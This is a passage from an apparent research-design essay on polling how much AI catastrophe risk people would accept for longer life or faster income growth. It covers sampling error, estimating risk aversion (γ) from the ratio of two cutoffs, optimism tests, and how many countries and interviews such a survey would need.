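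A headline such as "the country accepts a 1% risk" therefore combines a measurement with a political rule, and it leaves out sampling error. With 600 people in a group, the 50% could easily be 46% or 54%, which would put the median at about 0.5% or 1.3%. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* showed that the results of such surveys can move surprisingly far just by chance, depending on who hears which price. Protest answers can shift the median about as much. If ten of every 100 people in each group refused as a protest, leaving them out would raise the median from 1% to about 1.5%.

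### Estimating γ from two benefits

Votes on two benefits can also show how quickly extra income loses its value for people. Suppose the median cutoff is 1% for 20 more years of life, as above, and 0.5% for the faster income growth. Jones's formula gives much higher figures for both, but the ratio between them is informative. The table uses the same inputs as the earlier worked example.

| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for 20 more years | Ratio |
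|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 8.6% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 8.5% | 0.22 |

Under the formula, the observed ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a γ of about 2.1. At that value, the predicted cutoffs are 4.3% and 8.6%, almost nine times the observed ones. Respondents may have assumed that the real risk was nine times the stated one, which would lower both cutoffs by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. If they instead believed the stated risk but thought they had only a one-in-nine chance of getting either benefit, the estimate of γ would still be about 2.1. Arrow and colleagues report that market researchers also find that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand.

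The method fails if people distrust one promise more than the other. If respondents believed in the extra years but expected incomes to grow by only 5%, a ratio of 0.5 would imply a γ of about 1.75, and the pollster would have overestimated γ. This is another reason to ask how far people believed the offer. The pollster also needs a different version of the formula for people who care about distant generations, because they weigh the two benefits differently.

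### Testing whether optimism predicts the cutoff

The survey should include a standard optimism item, such as the Ipsos question about AI's benefits and drawbacks, in a separate part of the questionnaire. It should also include the question Jason Jones used about general willingness to take risks, to help separate that willingness from optimism about AI.

Within a country, the pollster should compare optimists and pessimists who voted on the same risk and the same benefit. Suppose 60% of optimists and 40% of pessimists accept a 1% risk in return for 20 more years. The gap may exist because optimists believed the offer while pessimists assumed that the true risk was higher. If it shrinks to 52% against 48% among people who believed both the risk and the benefit, most of it came from different beliefs about the offer. If it stays at 20 points, optimists are more willing to accept the same risk.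 The pollster should also compare people of similar age and income, since either could affect both optimism and the vote.

To separate the effects of income and optimism, the pollster needs countries with all four combinations of high or low income and high or low optimism about AI. Singapore (rich and optimistic), Kenya (poor and optimistic) and the United States (rich and pessimistic) cover three, and Egypt, which is fairly poor and pessimistic, would supply the fourth. If income determines cutoffs, Kenyans and Egyptians should accept more risk than Singaporeans and Americans. If optimism does, Singaporeans and Kenyans should accept more than Americans and Egyptians.

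Results from four countries could show that a theory is wrong but wouldn't be enough to establish one, because the countries also differ in religion, age and trust in government. With twenty or more countries, analysts could split each person's optimism into the national average and the person's difference from it, then estimate how each affects the vote. This would avoid the ecological fallacy.

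Four risks and two benefits make eight groups, and 600 people in each means 4,800 interviews per country, more than twice as many as Lundgren and Tallberg conducted. Twenty countries would need 96,000 interviews. A pollster with less money could halve the price by dropping the income package. The survey could then no longer estimate γ, but it would still test the link with optimism.
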